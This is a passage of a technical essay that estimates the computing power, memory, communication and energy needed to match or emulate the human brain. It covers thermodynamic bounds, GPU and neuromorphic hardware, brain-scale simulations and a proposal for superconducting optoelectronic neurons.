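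The reason is the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy, or disorder, can't decrease. Erasing a bit lowers the entropy of the computer's memory, so entropy has to rise somewhere else. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) explains that other parts of a computer or a brain can absorb some of it, but not indefinitely, so the machine must eventually push entropy into its surroundings. It does this by giving off heat. The minimum per bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is

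1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives 1.6×10^22 because he puts the minimum at 1.3×10^-21 joules. The formula gives that minimum with a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one, so he probably used the wrong logarithm. Perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, but this lowers the upper limit by less than a factor of two.

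### From erased bits to FLOPs

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so it loses at least as many bits as one number contains. With 8-bit numbers, 7×10^21 erasures per second allow about 10^21 FLOP/s. Real circuits also discard intermediate results. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the realistic loss at about N log N bits for N-bit numbers. Carlsmith cites a higher loss of 8N² bits for existing digital multiplier designs, or 512 bits for an 8-bit multiplication, which would reduce the ceiling to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

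These are ceilings for a computer that does ordinary arithmetic on 20 watts. They apply to the brain only if it does useful work equivalent to at most about one FLOP for each bit it erases, and no law of physics requires that. A computation that keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs need not erase anything, however long it is. For example, a computer needs a great many FLOPs to find the two prime factors of a large number, but no information has to be lost, because multiplying the factors gives the number back.

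*Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (Tkachenko, 2025) shows that a physical system could in principle do most of a neural network's arithmetic, the weighted sums, without erasing any information. Only the step where a unit switches on or off has to lose information. A network with 10^11 units, each switching about ten times a second, might therefore erase only 10^12 bits per second while doing far more arithmetic operations than that. Sandberg's figure for the brain is even lower, at 10^11 bits per second, and comes from a simple neuron model that loses about one bit per spike. If the brain worked like this, we could infer almost nothing from its energy use about how many FLOPs are needed to match it.

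There is little sign that the brain computes reversibly. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT of energy, largely to send a single pulse, and kT is about 1.4 times the Landauer limit. Neurons are also warm and large by the standards of reversible computing, and they rely on molecules drifting across gaps, which inevitably increases entropy. Michael Frank, a physicist who works on reversible computers, thought that some process in the brain might still come close to reversibility, but most of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that the FLOPs needed to match the brain were well below the number of bits it erases.

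Paul Christiano's argument gives a tighter ceiling and doesn't depend on erased bits. He was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its energy carrier, to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 of these molecules per second, so 2×10^19 FLOP/s should be enough. This estimate relies on an expert's judgement about biology, as does every argument that connects the Landauer limit to FLOPs. Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to require more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s, and noted that the most persuasive arguments barely use Landauer's principle.

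Some writers argue that the brain runs close to the limit. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* assumes a maximum of 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s and 128 erased bits per operation, which gives a minimum power of 2.37 watts. It compares this with its estimate of roughly 3 watts for the brain's computing and communication. But the 128 bits come from double-precision arithmetic, which is far more precise than anything neurons are known to do. At 16 bits per operation, the minimum falls to 0.3 watts. The estimate also assumes maximum firing rates, which are about a thousand times higher than average rates.

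The forum post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes a similar claim by a blogger, who argued that a synapse works like an analogue multiply-accumulate unit, which needs orders of magnitude more energy than a simple switch. If he is right about synapses, an engineer could improve on the brain's energy efficiency by less than its distance from the Landauer limit suggests.

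The limit is more useful as a check on very high estimates. Sandberg calculated that if every synapse did as much arithmetic as a compartment in a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation, the brain would be within a factor of 17 of the limit, or about 7 with the correct energy per bit. With 8-bit numbers, it would slightly exceed the limit. It is more likely that the simulation does far more arithmetic than a synapse's function requires than that synapses are efficient, as Sandberg concluded.

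The physicist Jared Kaplan made a similar point in Open Philanthropy's notes from a conversation with him. He compared the Landauer ceiling to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still thought the ceiling was a helpful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that a machine would need the computing power of a very detailed biological simulation.

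### Measuring communication instead

Computers spend a lot of time and energy moving data, and so does the brain. AI Impacts therefore compared them using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark for supercomputers. The test builds a large random network of points joined by links, called edges, and measures how quickly a machine can search outwards from one point along all of them. In the brain, neurons are the points and synapses are the edges, so each synaptic event counts as one traversal:

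1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS.

The fastest machine on this benchmark in 2014, the supercomputer Sequoia, reached 2.3×10^13, just inside the brain's range.

The comparison is imperfect. Each point in the benchmark's networks has 32 links on average, while AI Impacts puts the number for a neuron at 3,600 to 6,400. A spike might carry more information than a traversal, because its timing can matter. Many of the brain's connections are also short, which should make its network easier to handle than a random one.

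To convert an estimate of the brain's communication performance, in TEPS, into computing performance, in FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures for eight top supercomputers. The ratio was fairly consistent, at 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. Applying it to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

The conversion from traversals to FLOPs is the doubtful step. A traversal is a synaptic event, so the conversion amounts to using the synapse-count formula with 500 to 600 FLOPs per event. That number comes from how engineers built eight machines and isn't based on what a synapse does. The balance between arithmetic and communication in computers has changed over time, so the same method applied to another generation of machines would give a different answer for the same brain.

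Christiano suggested a looser comparison: if two computers are about equally good at something we can measure, the best guess is that they are about equally good at something we can't. He roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3×10^11 to other chips. This suggests that the brain's computation would be comparable to the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s, or lower. But storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, so the same reasoning applied to memory gives 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on either kind of communication estimate.

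### How far the methods agree

Carlsmith's synapse-count range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Moravec's 10^14 and all but the highest visual cortex estimates fall inside it, while Drexler's three fall at its low end or just below. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among synapse counts, because these estimates are based on what working software needs and don't depend on assumptions about what happens at a synapse. But they do depend on guesses about what share of the brain a task uses, and anyone who already expected an answer near 10^15 could easily have found a plausible share that produced it.

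The communication estimate also overlaps with the range but adds almost no independent evidence. The energy arguments are compatible with any value below about 10^19 to 10^21, so they don't help in choosing between 10^13 and 10^17. Only the retina networks give a clearly higher estimate. Most of that disagreement would disappear if a much smaller network predicted the same ganglion cells' responses equally well. Testing this would be fairly cheap because the recordings already exist.

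## Memory, data movement and power

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s covers only arithmetic. A fraction of one current AI chip can do that much arithmetic, but storing the brain's synaptic weights takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

### How much memory a synapse needs

The memory needed to store a synapse's strength depends on how precisely the brain sets it. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated this precision from a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus. Excitatory synapses there sit on dendritic spines, and a larger spine head usually means a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have had the same history of activity, so any difference in size between their spine heads shows how imprecisely the brain sets strength.

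Bartol and colleagues compared 17 such pairs, seven of them from two other animals. The standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3% of the average volume, while spine heads in general varied in volume by a factor of 60. They allowed neighbouring sizes to overlap by 31%, which makes each size about 17% larger than the one before. Since 1.17^26 is roughly 60, the range fits 26 distinguishable sizes, or log2(26) = 4.7 bits.

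Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the spine heads from the same block into bins and found 24 sizes, give or take five. A synapse would store 4.59 bits if every size were equally common, but the observed distribution of sizes gives 4.1 bits. This capacity may not be fixed, since *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that it rises after strong stimulation in another part of the rat hippocampus.

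This evidence all comes from a few hundred synapses in rats, but one byte per synapse looks like enough. A byte can store 256 levels, about ten times the number of distinguishable synaptic strengths that Bartol and colleagues found. At one byte each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses take 100 terabytes to one petabyte.

That byte records a synapse's strength but not which neurons it connects. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats the choice of target as information too, and even the simplest model of a stored synapse in Nowinski's *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) includes neuron identifiers. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, or about five bytes, so a program that lists every neuron's targets needs around six bytes per synapse. Many artificial neural networks avoid this by connecting every unit in one layer to every unit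 in the next, so that a weight's position in memory shows which units it connects.

### How many chips it takes

Rubin, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, is a current example of the chips that run most AI systems. NVIDIA, which makes it, lists 1.75×10^16 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, 288 gigabytes of memory and a reading speed of 1.92×10^13 bytes per second. Dividing the brain's requirements by these figures gives the number of chips:

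| Task | Chips for 10^14 synapses | Chips for 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Perform 10^15 operations per second | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Store one byte per synapse | 350 | 3,500 |
| Read every byte once a second | 5 | 52 |
| Read every byte once a millisecond | 5,200 | 52,000 |

Storage needs at least 6,000 times as many chips as arithmetic does. NVIDIA sells Rubin in racks of 72, so the weights would fill five to about 50 racks. Storing the targets as well would take six times as many racks.

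Reading speed matters less than storage if the program reads a weight only when a spike arrives. At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, the program reads each weight about once a second, and a Rubin chip can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds. If the program instead updates every synapse at every one-millisecond time-step, reading speed becomes the limit, and the program needs 15 times as many chips as it would need for storage alone.

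The imbalance between arithmetic and memory has grown since Carlsmith wrote. Rubin does 16-bit arithmetic about 40 times as fast as the V100, but it reads its memory only 19 times as fast and holds nine times as much data. At 8-bit precision, it can perform about 900 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. That suits most AI services, because a chip can read a weight once and apply it to many users' requests. An emulated brain would do perhaps 1 to 100 operations for each weight it read, leaving at least 89% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Several copies of one brain could share each reading until they learned different things and their weights diverged.

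The chips also have to tell one another which neurons have fired. If the program spreads a brain with 10^14 synapses over 350 chips at random, nearly every chip will hold some of a typical neuron's targets, and so will need to receive nearly every spike. At five bytes per spike and 1 Hz, each chip receives

8.6×10^10 neurons × 1 spike per second × 5 bytes = 4.3×10^11 bytes per second.

This is about twice what Rubin's network connection can take in. At a firing rate of 0.1 Hz, it is a fifth of the capacity, and placing strongly connected neurons on the same chip would reduce the traffic further. So communication is a serious constraint, but it depends more than storage does on the firing rate and on how well programmers lay out the network.

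All these calculations assume one stored number per synapse. A machine that does the brain's tasks in some other way might need far fewer stored numbers. NVIDIA markets its racks for models with a trillion parameters, and at one byte per parameter such a model would fit in the memory of four Rubin chips.

### A claim that GPUs face insurmountable barriers

The arithmetic in *The Dimensionality Gap*, a preprint posted in March 2026, is too unreliable to support the paper's conclusion that communication, memory bandwidth and energy are barriers to emulating a brain on GPUs.

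A chip is flat, which limits communication compared with the brain's three-dimensional wiring. For N neurons, the number of connections that can cross the middle grows as N^(2/3) in a solid and as N^(1/2) on a surface, so a flat layout allows fewer by a factor of N^(1/6). For 8.6×10^10 neurons that factor is 66, but the preprint gives 660. The preprint also puts the speed of NVIDIA's older H100 chip at about 10^13 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The real speed is about 10^15, so the preprint's figure for energy per operation is around 100 times too high.

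Its formula for memory bandwidth is sound. Each spike makes the machine read a weight and write a result for every target, at four bytes each:

8.6×10^10 neurons × 1 spike per second × 7,000 targets × 8 bytes = 4.8×10^15 bytes per second.

The figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron is again the cortical average, misapplied to the whole brain. The preprint then compares the total with the memory bandwidth of a single H100 and finds the chip about 1,400 times too slow. But a brain emulation would use many GPUs. 250 Rubin chips could read the weights fast enough, and storing the weights would take more chips than that.

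The preprint makes a better point about scattered data. GPUs reach full reading speed only on long unbroken stretches of memory, and the preprint says scattered data cuts that to 1 to 10%. The work would then need 2,500 to 25,000 chips instead of 250. That is expensive, but NVIDIA already quotes specifications for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and says it is working on one in Japan with 27,500. The preprint itself puts the necessary cluster at 10^4 to 10^6 GPUs and calls that impractical. The lower part of that range is now within what companies build, so the barriers there are better described as costs. The preprint recommends optical links as part of the solution, but the case for them has to rest on other evidence.

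### Energy per operation

If the brain's 20 watts support 10^15 synaptic events per second, each event uses

20 ÷ 10^15 = 2×10^-14 joules,

or 20 femtojoules (fJ). This is the most flattering figure for the brain, because 10^15 is the top of Carlsmith's range for synaptic events. At 10^14 events per second each one uses 200 fJ, and at 10^13 it uses 2,000 fJ. All three figures include everything else the brain spends energy on, such as keeping its cells alive.

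In arithmetic alone, chips are already close to the brain's efficiency. NVIDIA's 40,000-GPU site draws 100 megawatts and performs up to 7×10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. At peak speed, each operation takes 143 fJ, so 10^15 FLOP/s takes 143 watts, about seven times the brain's power. If the brain handles only 10^14 events per second and one FLOP is enough for each, the arithmetic takes 14 watts, less than the brain uses.

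They are much further behind when the data has to come from memory. The same site can read 8×10^17 bytes per second. If all its power went into reading, each byte would take 125 picojoules, nearly 900 times the energy of one operation. The true figure must be lower, because the power also runs the arithmetic units and the network. At 125 picojoules per byte, fetching one byte for each of 10^14 to 10^15 events per second would take 12.5 to 125 kilowatts. At a tenth of that energy per byte, it would still take 60 to 600 times the brain's power.

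The chips that hold the weights draw power even when idle. The site's power budget works out at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. Most of that is for the GPU itself, which has a reported rating of 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. At full load, 350 to 3,500 GPUs would use about 0.9 to 9 megawatts. They would use less when mostly idle, but still far more than the brain's 20 watts.

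### Why separating memory from the processor costs so much

A synapse's strength is a physical property of the synapse, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from elsewhere. Most computers use the von Neumann architecture, in which the processor fetches data from a separate memory. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, and longer wires take more energy to charge. Data moves a few micrometres within an arithmetic unit, but millimetres or more from a memory chip to the processor.

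Fetching data also takes time, which badly slows simulations of spiking neurons. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that an arriving spike needs very little arithmetic but makes the processor access scattered memory addresses, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. Adding processors spreads each neuron's targets more thinly, leaving each processor with even less work per spike.

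One remedy is to give every core its own memory. Schöfmann and colleagues tried this on Graphcore's IPU chip with a widely used test model of the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, which has about 77,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 3×10^8 synapses. At each time-step, every core updates its neurons and records which have fired. The cores exchange lists of these spikes, then look up each spike's target neurons and add the synaptic weights to their inputs. Each core holds only the synapses running from one group of neurons to another, so it receives only the spikes it might need.

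Four IPUs ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time, a record. With eight IPUs, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times real time, even though the machine could do twice as much arithmetic. Memory this close to the cores also takes up a lot of chip area. The model needed four IPUs to fit, and at that density 10^14 synapses would need 1.3 million IPUs.

### Measured energy per synaptic event

Because so many groups have run the same test model, it allows a fairly direct comparison between machines. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected the results up to 2023. They divide the energy a machine uses by the number of synaptic events it simulates. For the four IPUs, 15 minutes of simulated activity took 11,362 joules and produced 2.2×10^8 spikes with 3,880 targets each:

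11,362 ÷ (2.2×10^8 × 3,880) ≈ 1.3×10^-8 joules, or 13 nanojoules.

The last column below multiplies each machine's energy per event by 10^14 events per second, a middling estimate for the human brain.

| Hardware | Speed (real time = 1) | Nanojoules per event | Power at 10^14 events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-node computer cluster, 2018 | 0.4 | 9,900 | 990 MW |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 1 | 600 | 60 MW |
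| One RTX 4090 GPU, 2023 | 3.7 | 74 | 7.4 MW |
| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips, 2023 | 20 | 48 | 4.8 MW |
| Four IPUs, 2026 | 22.7 | 13 | 1.3 MW |
| Human brain | 1 | 0.0002 | 20 W |

The energy per event fell by a factor of about 750 in eight years, but the best of these machines still uses 65,000 times as much as the brain. The IPUs' figure is somewhat low by comparison because it covers only the chips, while neuroAIx's includes external memory and other parts of the boards. A single reconfigurable chip has reached 9 nanojoules per event, also counting only the chip, while running slightly faster than real time.

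Thirteen nanojoules is also about 100 times the most energy that fetching a byte from Rubin's memory could take, so the estimates for Rubin are optimistic. Besides fetching a weight for each event, the machine has to look up the event's target and delay, update every neuron up to 10,000 times per simulated second, and keep all its cores synchronized.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic hardware addresses the problem by arranging memory and circuits more like neurons and synapses, which usually makes it less flexible. SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, connects many small processors through a network designed for spikes. Its engineers planned for time-steps of one millisecond, but the cortex model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so SpiNNaker at first ran it 20 times slower than real time. It reached real time in 2019 after researchers reorganised the work specifically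 for this model.

Other designs impose stricter limits. Schöfmann and colleagues note that Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth restrict weight precision, delays and neuron behaviour. BrainScaleS-2, which imitates neurons with analogue circuits, has 131,072 synapses per chip, so it would need more than 2,000 chips to hold the model of one square millimetre of cortex that fits on four IPUs.

The largest neuromorphic systems have about a hundredth of the brain's neurons and a thousandth of its synapses. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in 2025, supports over 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2 kilowatts. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States runs a version of SpiNNaker2, the successor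 to SpiNNaker, that has about 175,000 cores and is meant for 150 to 180 million neurons.

These numbers describe capacity, and none of the machines has reproduced an animal's brain. Their neurons also have few connections. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with an average of over 1,000 in the human brain. Reaching 10^14 synapses would take roughly 800 Hala Points or 1,000 Darwin Monkeys. Either set would draw about 2 megawatts, which is no improvement on the power implied by the IPUs' measured energy use. However, the neuromorphic figure is based on maximum power and may overstate what a network with little activity would use.

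### Simulations as large as a brain

Supercomputers have now simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 10^14 synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The network needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. That many nodes have about 2.7 petabytes between them, or 27 bytes per synapse. The run on 18,432 nodes sustained 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of their peak.

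Communication was a large part of the difficulty. The average message between processes was 357 bytes, but the network reaches full speed only with messages of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages that were heading the same way. Because spikes arrived an average of 76 time-steps after they were fired, the team could also send them early, while the processors were still computing. Together these changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as one using standard communication software.

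Brain scans determined how many neurons went into each small region and how strongly the regions connected, but the program chose individual synapses at random and kept them fixed, so the network did not learn. Because the wiring is random, the program can regenerate each synapse from a random seed when needed instead of storing it. This cut memory use to 22% in a test on a small part of the network. The method would not work for a brain that has learned something, because its synapse strengths hold information that a random seed cannot reproduce.

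Feng and colleagues show patterns of firing in a normal and an epileptic version of the network, but they don't show the network performing a task. They acknowledge a mismatch between the simulated activity and real brain scans. The core of the simulation took about 49 minutes, but they don't say how long a period of brain activity it covered or how much power it used, so we can't tell from this run what a real-time simulation would require.

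The Digital Brain, from Fudan University, simulated 86 billion neurons and 4.8×10^13 synapses on 14,012 GPUs in 2024. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Digital Brain saved memory by not storing individual synapses. In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse cortex with 9 million neurons, in much greater biological detail, on 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer. That is about 62 neurons per node, compared with 4.7 million in CerebroSim. LineShine's nodes are roughly 40 times as fast as Fugaku's, so most of the difference comes from the extra detail or from how the teams spread the work.

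| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 8.6×10^10 | 10^14 |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 GPUs | 8.6×10^10 | 4.8×10^13 |
| Random network (Golosio and colleagues) | 1,024 GPUs | 2.3×10^8 | 2.6×10^12 |
| Mouse cortex | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 9×10^6 | 2.6×10^10 |
| Macaque visual areas (Golosio and colleagues) | 32 GPUs | 4.1×10^6 | 2.4×10^10 |

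Tangermann's news article *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* said researchers had shown that a network as large as the human cortex could run on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. The researchers, Golosio and colleagues, actually ran the network of 230 million neurons in the table, on an Italian machine called Leonardo. To estimate the memory that larger networks would need, they had four processes each build the share of the network it would hold in a bigger machine, without simulating any activity. From this they extrapolated to 2×10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER. The estimate is plausible, especially since CerebroSim has reached the same number of synapses, but it only projects what would fit in memory, not how fast it would run.

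Their macaque simulation had a measured speed 15 times slower than real time, with 0.005% as many neurons as a human brain has. It covers a small patch from each of 32 visual areas and ran on 32 V100 chips, one per area because each chip's memory could hold only one patch. Together the chips can perform 3.2×10^15 FLOP/s, three times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a whole human brain.

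## The case for light as the wiring between artificial neurons

Moving signals between chips is one of the main obstacles to simulating a brain, and some engineers want to send those signals as light. Jeffrey Shainline, a physicist who spent over a decade at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has worked out one such machine in detail, which he calls a superconducting optoelectronic network (Shainline 2020, *Optoelectronic Intelligence*). Its neurons would compute with superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance when very cold, and would signal to each other with faint flashes of light. The whole machine would run at about 4 kelvin, or four degrees Celsius above absolute zero.

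Shainline argues that brain-like systems need neurons with thousands of direct connections, which light can provide but electrical wires can't. He adds that detectors able to register a single photon save enough energy to offset the energy used for refrigeration.

### How many connections a neuron needs

Shainline's reason for wanting so many connections is that a brain has to combine information from distant regions quickly. He measures this by the average path length, the number of connections a signal must cross to get from one neuron to another. In a random network of N neurons with k connections each, the average path length L is approximately

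L = (ln N − 0.577) ÷ ln k + 1/2.

For a million neurons, a path length of two requires about 6,800 connections per neuron, while a path length of three requires 200. *Considerations for Neuromorphic Supercomputing in Semiconducting and Superconducting Optoelectronic Hardware* (Primavera and Shainline, 2021) gives nearly the same figures. By its figures, each neuron in a network of 100 million needs over 100,000 connections to keep the average path at two steps, or over 1,000 to keep it at three.

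Shainline had earlier said, in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018), that a million neurons with 1,000 connections each would have a path length of two. This underestimates the connections needed, because the paper's version of the formula has the 1/2 in the wrong place. A neuron with 1,000 connections can reach at most 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million others in two steps, and only if no two routes lead to the same neuron. In a random network many routes overlap, which leaves about a third of the neurons more than two steps away.

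The correction makes the requirement look stricter, but allowing three steps instead of two cuts the number of connections by a factor of 34, and nobody has shown that intelligence needs the shorter path. Primavera and Shainline point to the human hippocampus, which has roughly 100 million neurons with 10,000 to 50,000 connections each. That is evidence about how the brain is built, and a machine that does the same tasks in another way might manage with longer paths, as the image classifier ResNet-152 does with its 152 layers. A machine that copies the brain's wiring can't use longer paths to reduce the number of connections, since cortical neurons average about 10,000 synapses.

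### Why electronic neurons share their wires

An electrical signal has to charge the wire and the input of every device it reaches, so each extra receiver slows the signal or requires more current. The number of receivers one device can drive directly is called its fan-out. In his 2018 paper, Shainline puts the practical fan-out of ordinary transistor circuits at about ten. In his 2020 article, he gives a usual limit of two for superconducting circuits without light.

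Engineers get around this by letting neurons share a network. Each neuron has an address, and when it fires, it sends its address down a common line. Routers look up the neuron's targets in a table and pass the message on. If many neurons fire at once, their messages queue. As the network grows, either the delays get longer or the neurons have to fire less often.

Queuing is a smaller problem at the brain's own pace. If neurons fire at an average of 1 Hz and their spikes are spread evenly over time, a line that carries 100 million addresses a second could serve 100 million neurons. Shainline replies that neurons often fire in coordinated bursts, which is when a shared network is slowest. But in a simulation that updates once a millisecond, a delay matters little until it approaches a millisecond, and SpiNNaker ran the test model of the cortex in real time with a shared network.

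### What light changes, and what it costs

Photons have no electric charge, so branching a waveguide adds no capacitance for the sender to charge. A pulse can reach as many receivers as it has photons. This is the strongest part of the case for light because it follows directly from the physics.

Light also has drawbacks. Each additional receiver needs its own photons, and waveguides lose some light. Light sources are inefficient, so Shainline doesn't think it worth making light for a neuron with only a few connections. In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018) therefore considered a mixed network in which neurons with up to 20 connections use electrical signals. They calculated that a standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer could hold about 4 million neurons in the mixed network, compared with just over a million if all of them used light.

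Direct connections are also hard to change, because engineers can edit a routing table but can't move a waveguide after it is manufactured. The machine could reduce the strength of unwanted connections to zero, but it could form a new one only if the designers had included a spare. Primavera and Shainline call this inflexibility a chief disadvantage compared with reconfigurable digital systems.

### The parts of the proposed neuron

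Each synapse has a very thin superconducting wire that sits on top of a waveguide and carries a small current. When the wire absorbs a photon, it briefly becomes resistive and pushes its current into a neighbouring circuit, where the current reaches a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. The junction has no resistance until the current exceeds a critical value, at which point it sends identical tiny pulses of magnetic flux, called fluxons, into a superconducting loop.

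The synapse's weight is the number of fluxons that one photon sets off. A steady current through the junction controls this number, and a second loop stores the setting as a circulating current that uses no power. Primavera and Shainline estimate that a loop five micrometres square could hold over 1,000 levels, far more than the 26 distinguishable strengths that Bartol and colleagues inferred for rat synapses. The stored weights disappear if the machine warms up, so they would need a backup elsewhere.

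The fluxons increase the current in the synapse's loop. This current drains through a resistor, so the effect of a spike fades over a time the designers can choose. Magnetic coupling sums the currents from all the synapses, with intermediate loops acting as dendrites. When the total exceeds the critical current of another junction, the neuron fires.

To fire, the superconducting neuron has to switch on a light-emitting diode (LED), which needs about one volt, while superconducting circuits work at about a thousandth of a volt. The design raises the voltage with an amplifier in which a small pulse heats a superconducting strip until it becomes resistive. The higher voltage sends current through the LED, which emits a pulse of about 10,000 photons. Branching waveguides deliver around ten photons to each of 1,000 synapses. Each synapse either registers the pulse or doesn't, so the pulse's brightness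 carries no information. For learning, photons from the neurons on both sides of a synapse trigger circuits that adjust its stored weight.

Because each synapse holds its own weight, the machine does not have to fetch weights from a separate memory. Electronic neuromorphic chips that keep memory beside their circuits share this advantage.

### Whether the cooling pays for itself

Photons arrive at random, so the system must allow for some undetected pulses. If a detector registers 70% of photons and an average of seven reach it per pulse, the chance of missing a pulse entirely is e^(−0.7 × 7), or 0.7%. Seven of these infrared photons carry a total of 0.9×10^-18 joules.

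The refrigerator then multiplies the energy needed. Removing one watt of heat at 4.2 kelvin from a machine in a 300-kelvin room takes at least (300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2, or about 70 watts. The best existing systems use just under 400 watts, and Primavera and Shainline assume 1,000. On that assumption, the light for one synaptic event takes about 1 femtojoule (fJ), including refrigeration.

A room-temperature machine would detect light with photodiodes. To switch a transistor directly, the photodiode's current has to charge the photodiode itself, the wiring and the transistor's input to about 0.8 volts. With a capacitance of one femtofarad, which is demanding but realistic, this takes about 5,000 photons, or 0.7 fJ. Primavera and Shainline conclude that with equally efficient light sources, a spike uses nearly the same energy in both systems. Cooling therefore saves about as much energy at the detector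 as it consumes.

Any net saving has to come from the light source. A cold detector needs about a thousandth as much light as a room-temperature one, so the LEDs can be much dimmer. Cooling also makes many light sources more efficient, by about 100 times according to Shainline's 2018 paper, and lets silicon emit useful light. Room-temperature designs would need light sources made from other semiconductors, which are difficult to put on silicon chips by the million.

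Measured efficiencies don't yet support the hope for silicon light sources. Primavera and Shainline report an efficiency of about 10^-6 (0.0001%) for the kind of cold silicon LED they favour. Researchers have reached 0.1 to 1% with silicon at room temperature, but not in devices that are both small and bright enough for this purpose.

Cold detectors have a clearer advantage at the brain's firing rates because they use no power while idle. A photodiode might leak about a nanowatt continuously, which adds up to 100 kilowatts across 10^14 synapses even if no neuron fires. Engineers are developing photodiodes that work without an applied voltage, which could avoid this problem.

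### How many wafers a cortex would take

Waveguides have to sit further apart than electrical wires because of light's wavelength, so they take up a lot of space. Shainline estimates the number of neurons that fit on a wafer as

N = 2√2 × r² × (p ÷ (w × k))²,

where r is the wafer's radius, p the number of stacked waveguide layers, w the distance from one waveguide to the next and k the number of connections per neuron. The factor 2√2 × r² is the area of an octagon cut from the wafer. With a radius of 150 millimetres, six layers, a spacing of 1.5 micrometres and 1,000 connections,

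N = 2.83 × (0.15 m)² × (6 ÷ (1.5×10^-6 m × 1,000))² ≈ 1.0×10^6.

Shainline assumes the cortex has 10 billion neurons, so a machine to match it would need 10,000 wafers. He calculates that these, with the optical fibres between them, would fit in a space two metres on a side. The wafers would give off about one watt each, or 10 kilowatts in total. Refrigeration would use 1,000 watts to remove each watt of heat, raising the power needed to 10 megawatts. The machine would run 30,000 times as fast as the brain.

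But this machine would have only 10^13 synapses, while the human neocortex has 1.6×10^14 by the 2001 count. Shainline describes the cortex as having thousands of connections per neuron, then bases the wafer count on 1,000. The formula squares k, the number of connections per neuron, so with 10,000 connections per neuron, each wafer holds only about 10,000 neurons, and 10 billion neurons need a million wafers.

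Shainline says a chip factory devoted to the project could make several brain-scale systems a year, but at the same pace a million-wafer system would take at least a decade. Even with the wafers packed as tightly as in his design, the machine would be over nine metres on a side. Each neuron would have to send ten times as many photons, so at the same firing rate the power would rise to about 100 megawatts.

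More waveguide layers would help, since p is squared too, but it would take 60 of them to get back to a million neurons per wafer. The formula may also overestimate how many neurons fit. In their more detailed layout, Shainline and colleagues needed nine pairs of layers to fit a million neurons with only about 200 synapses each. At that density, the neocortex's 1.6×10^14 synapses would take 800,000 wafers, so both methods give roughly a million wafers.

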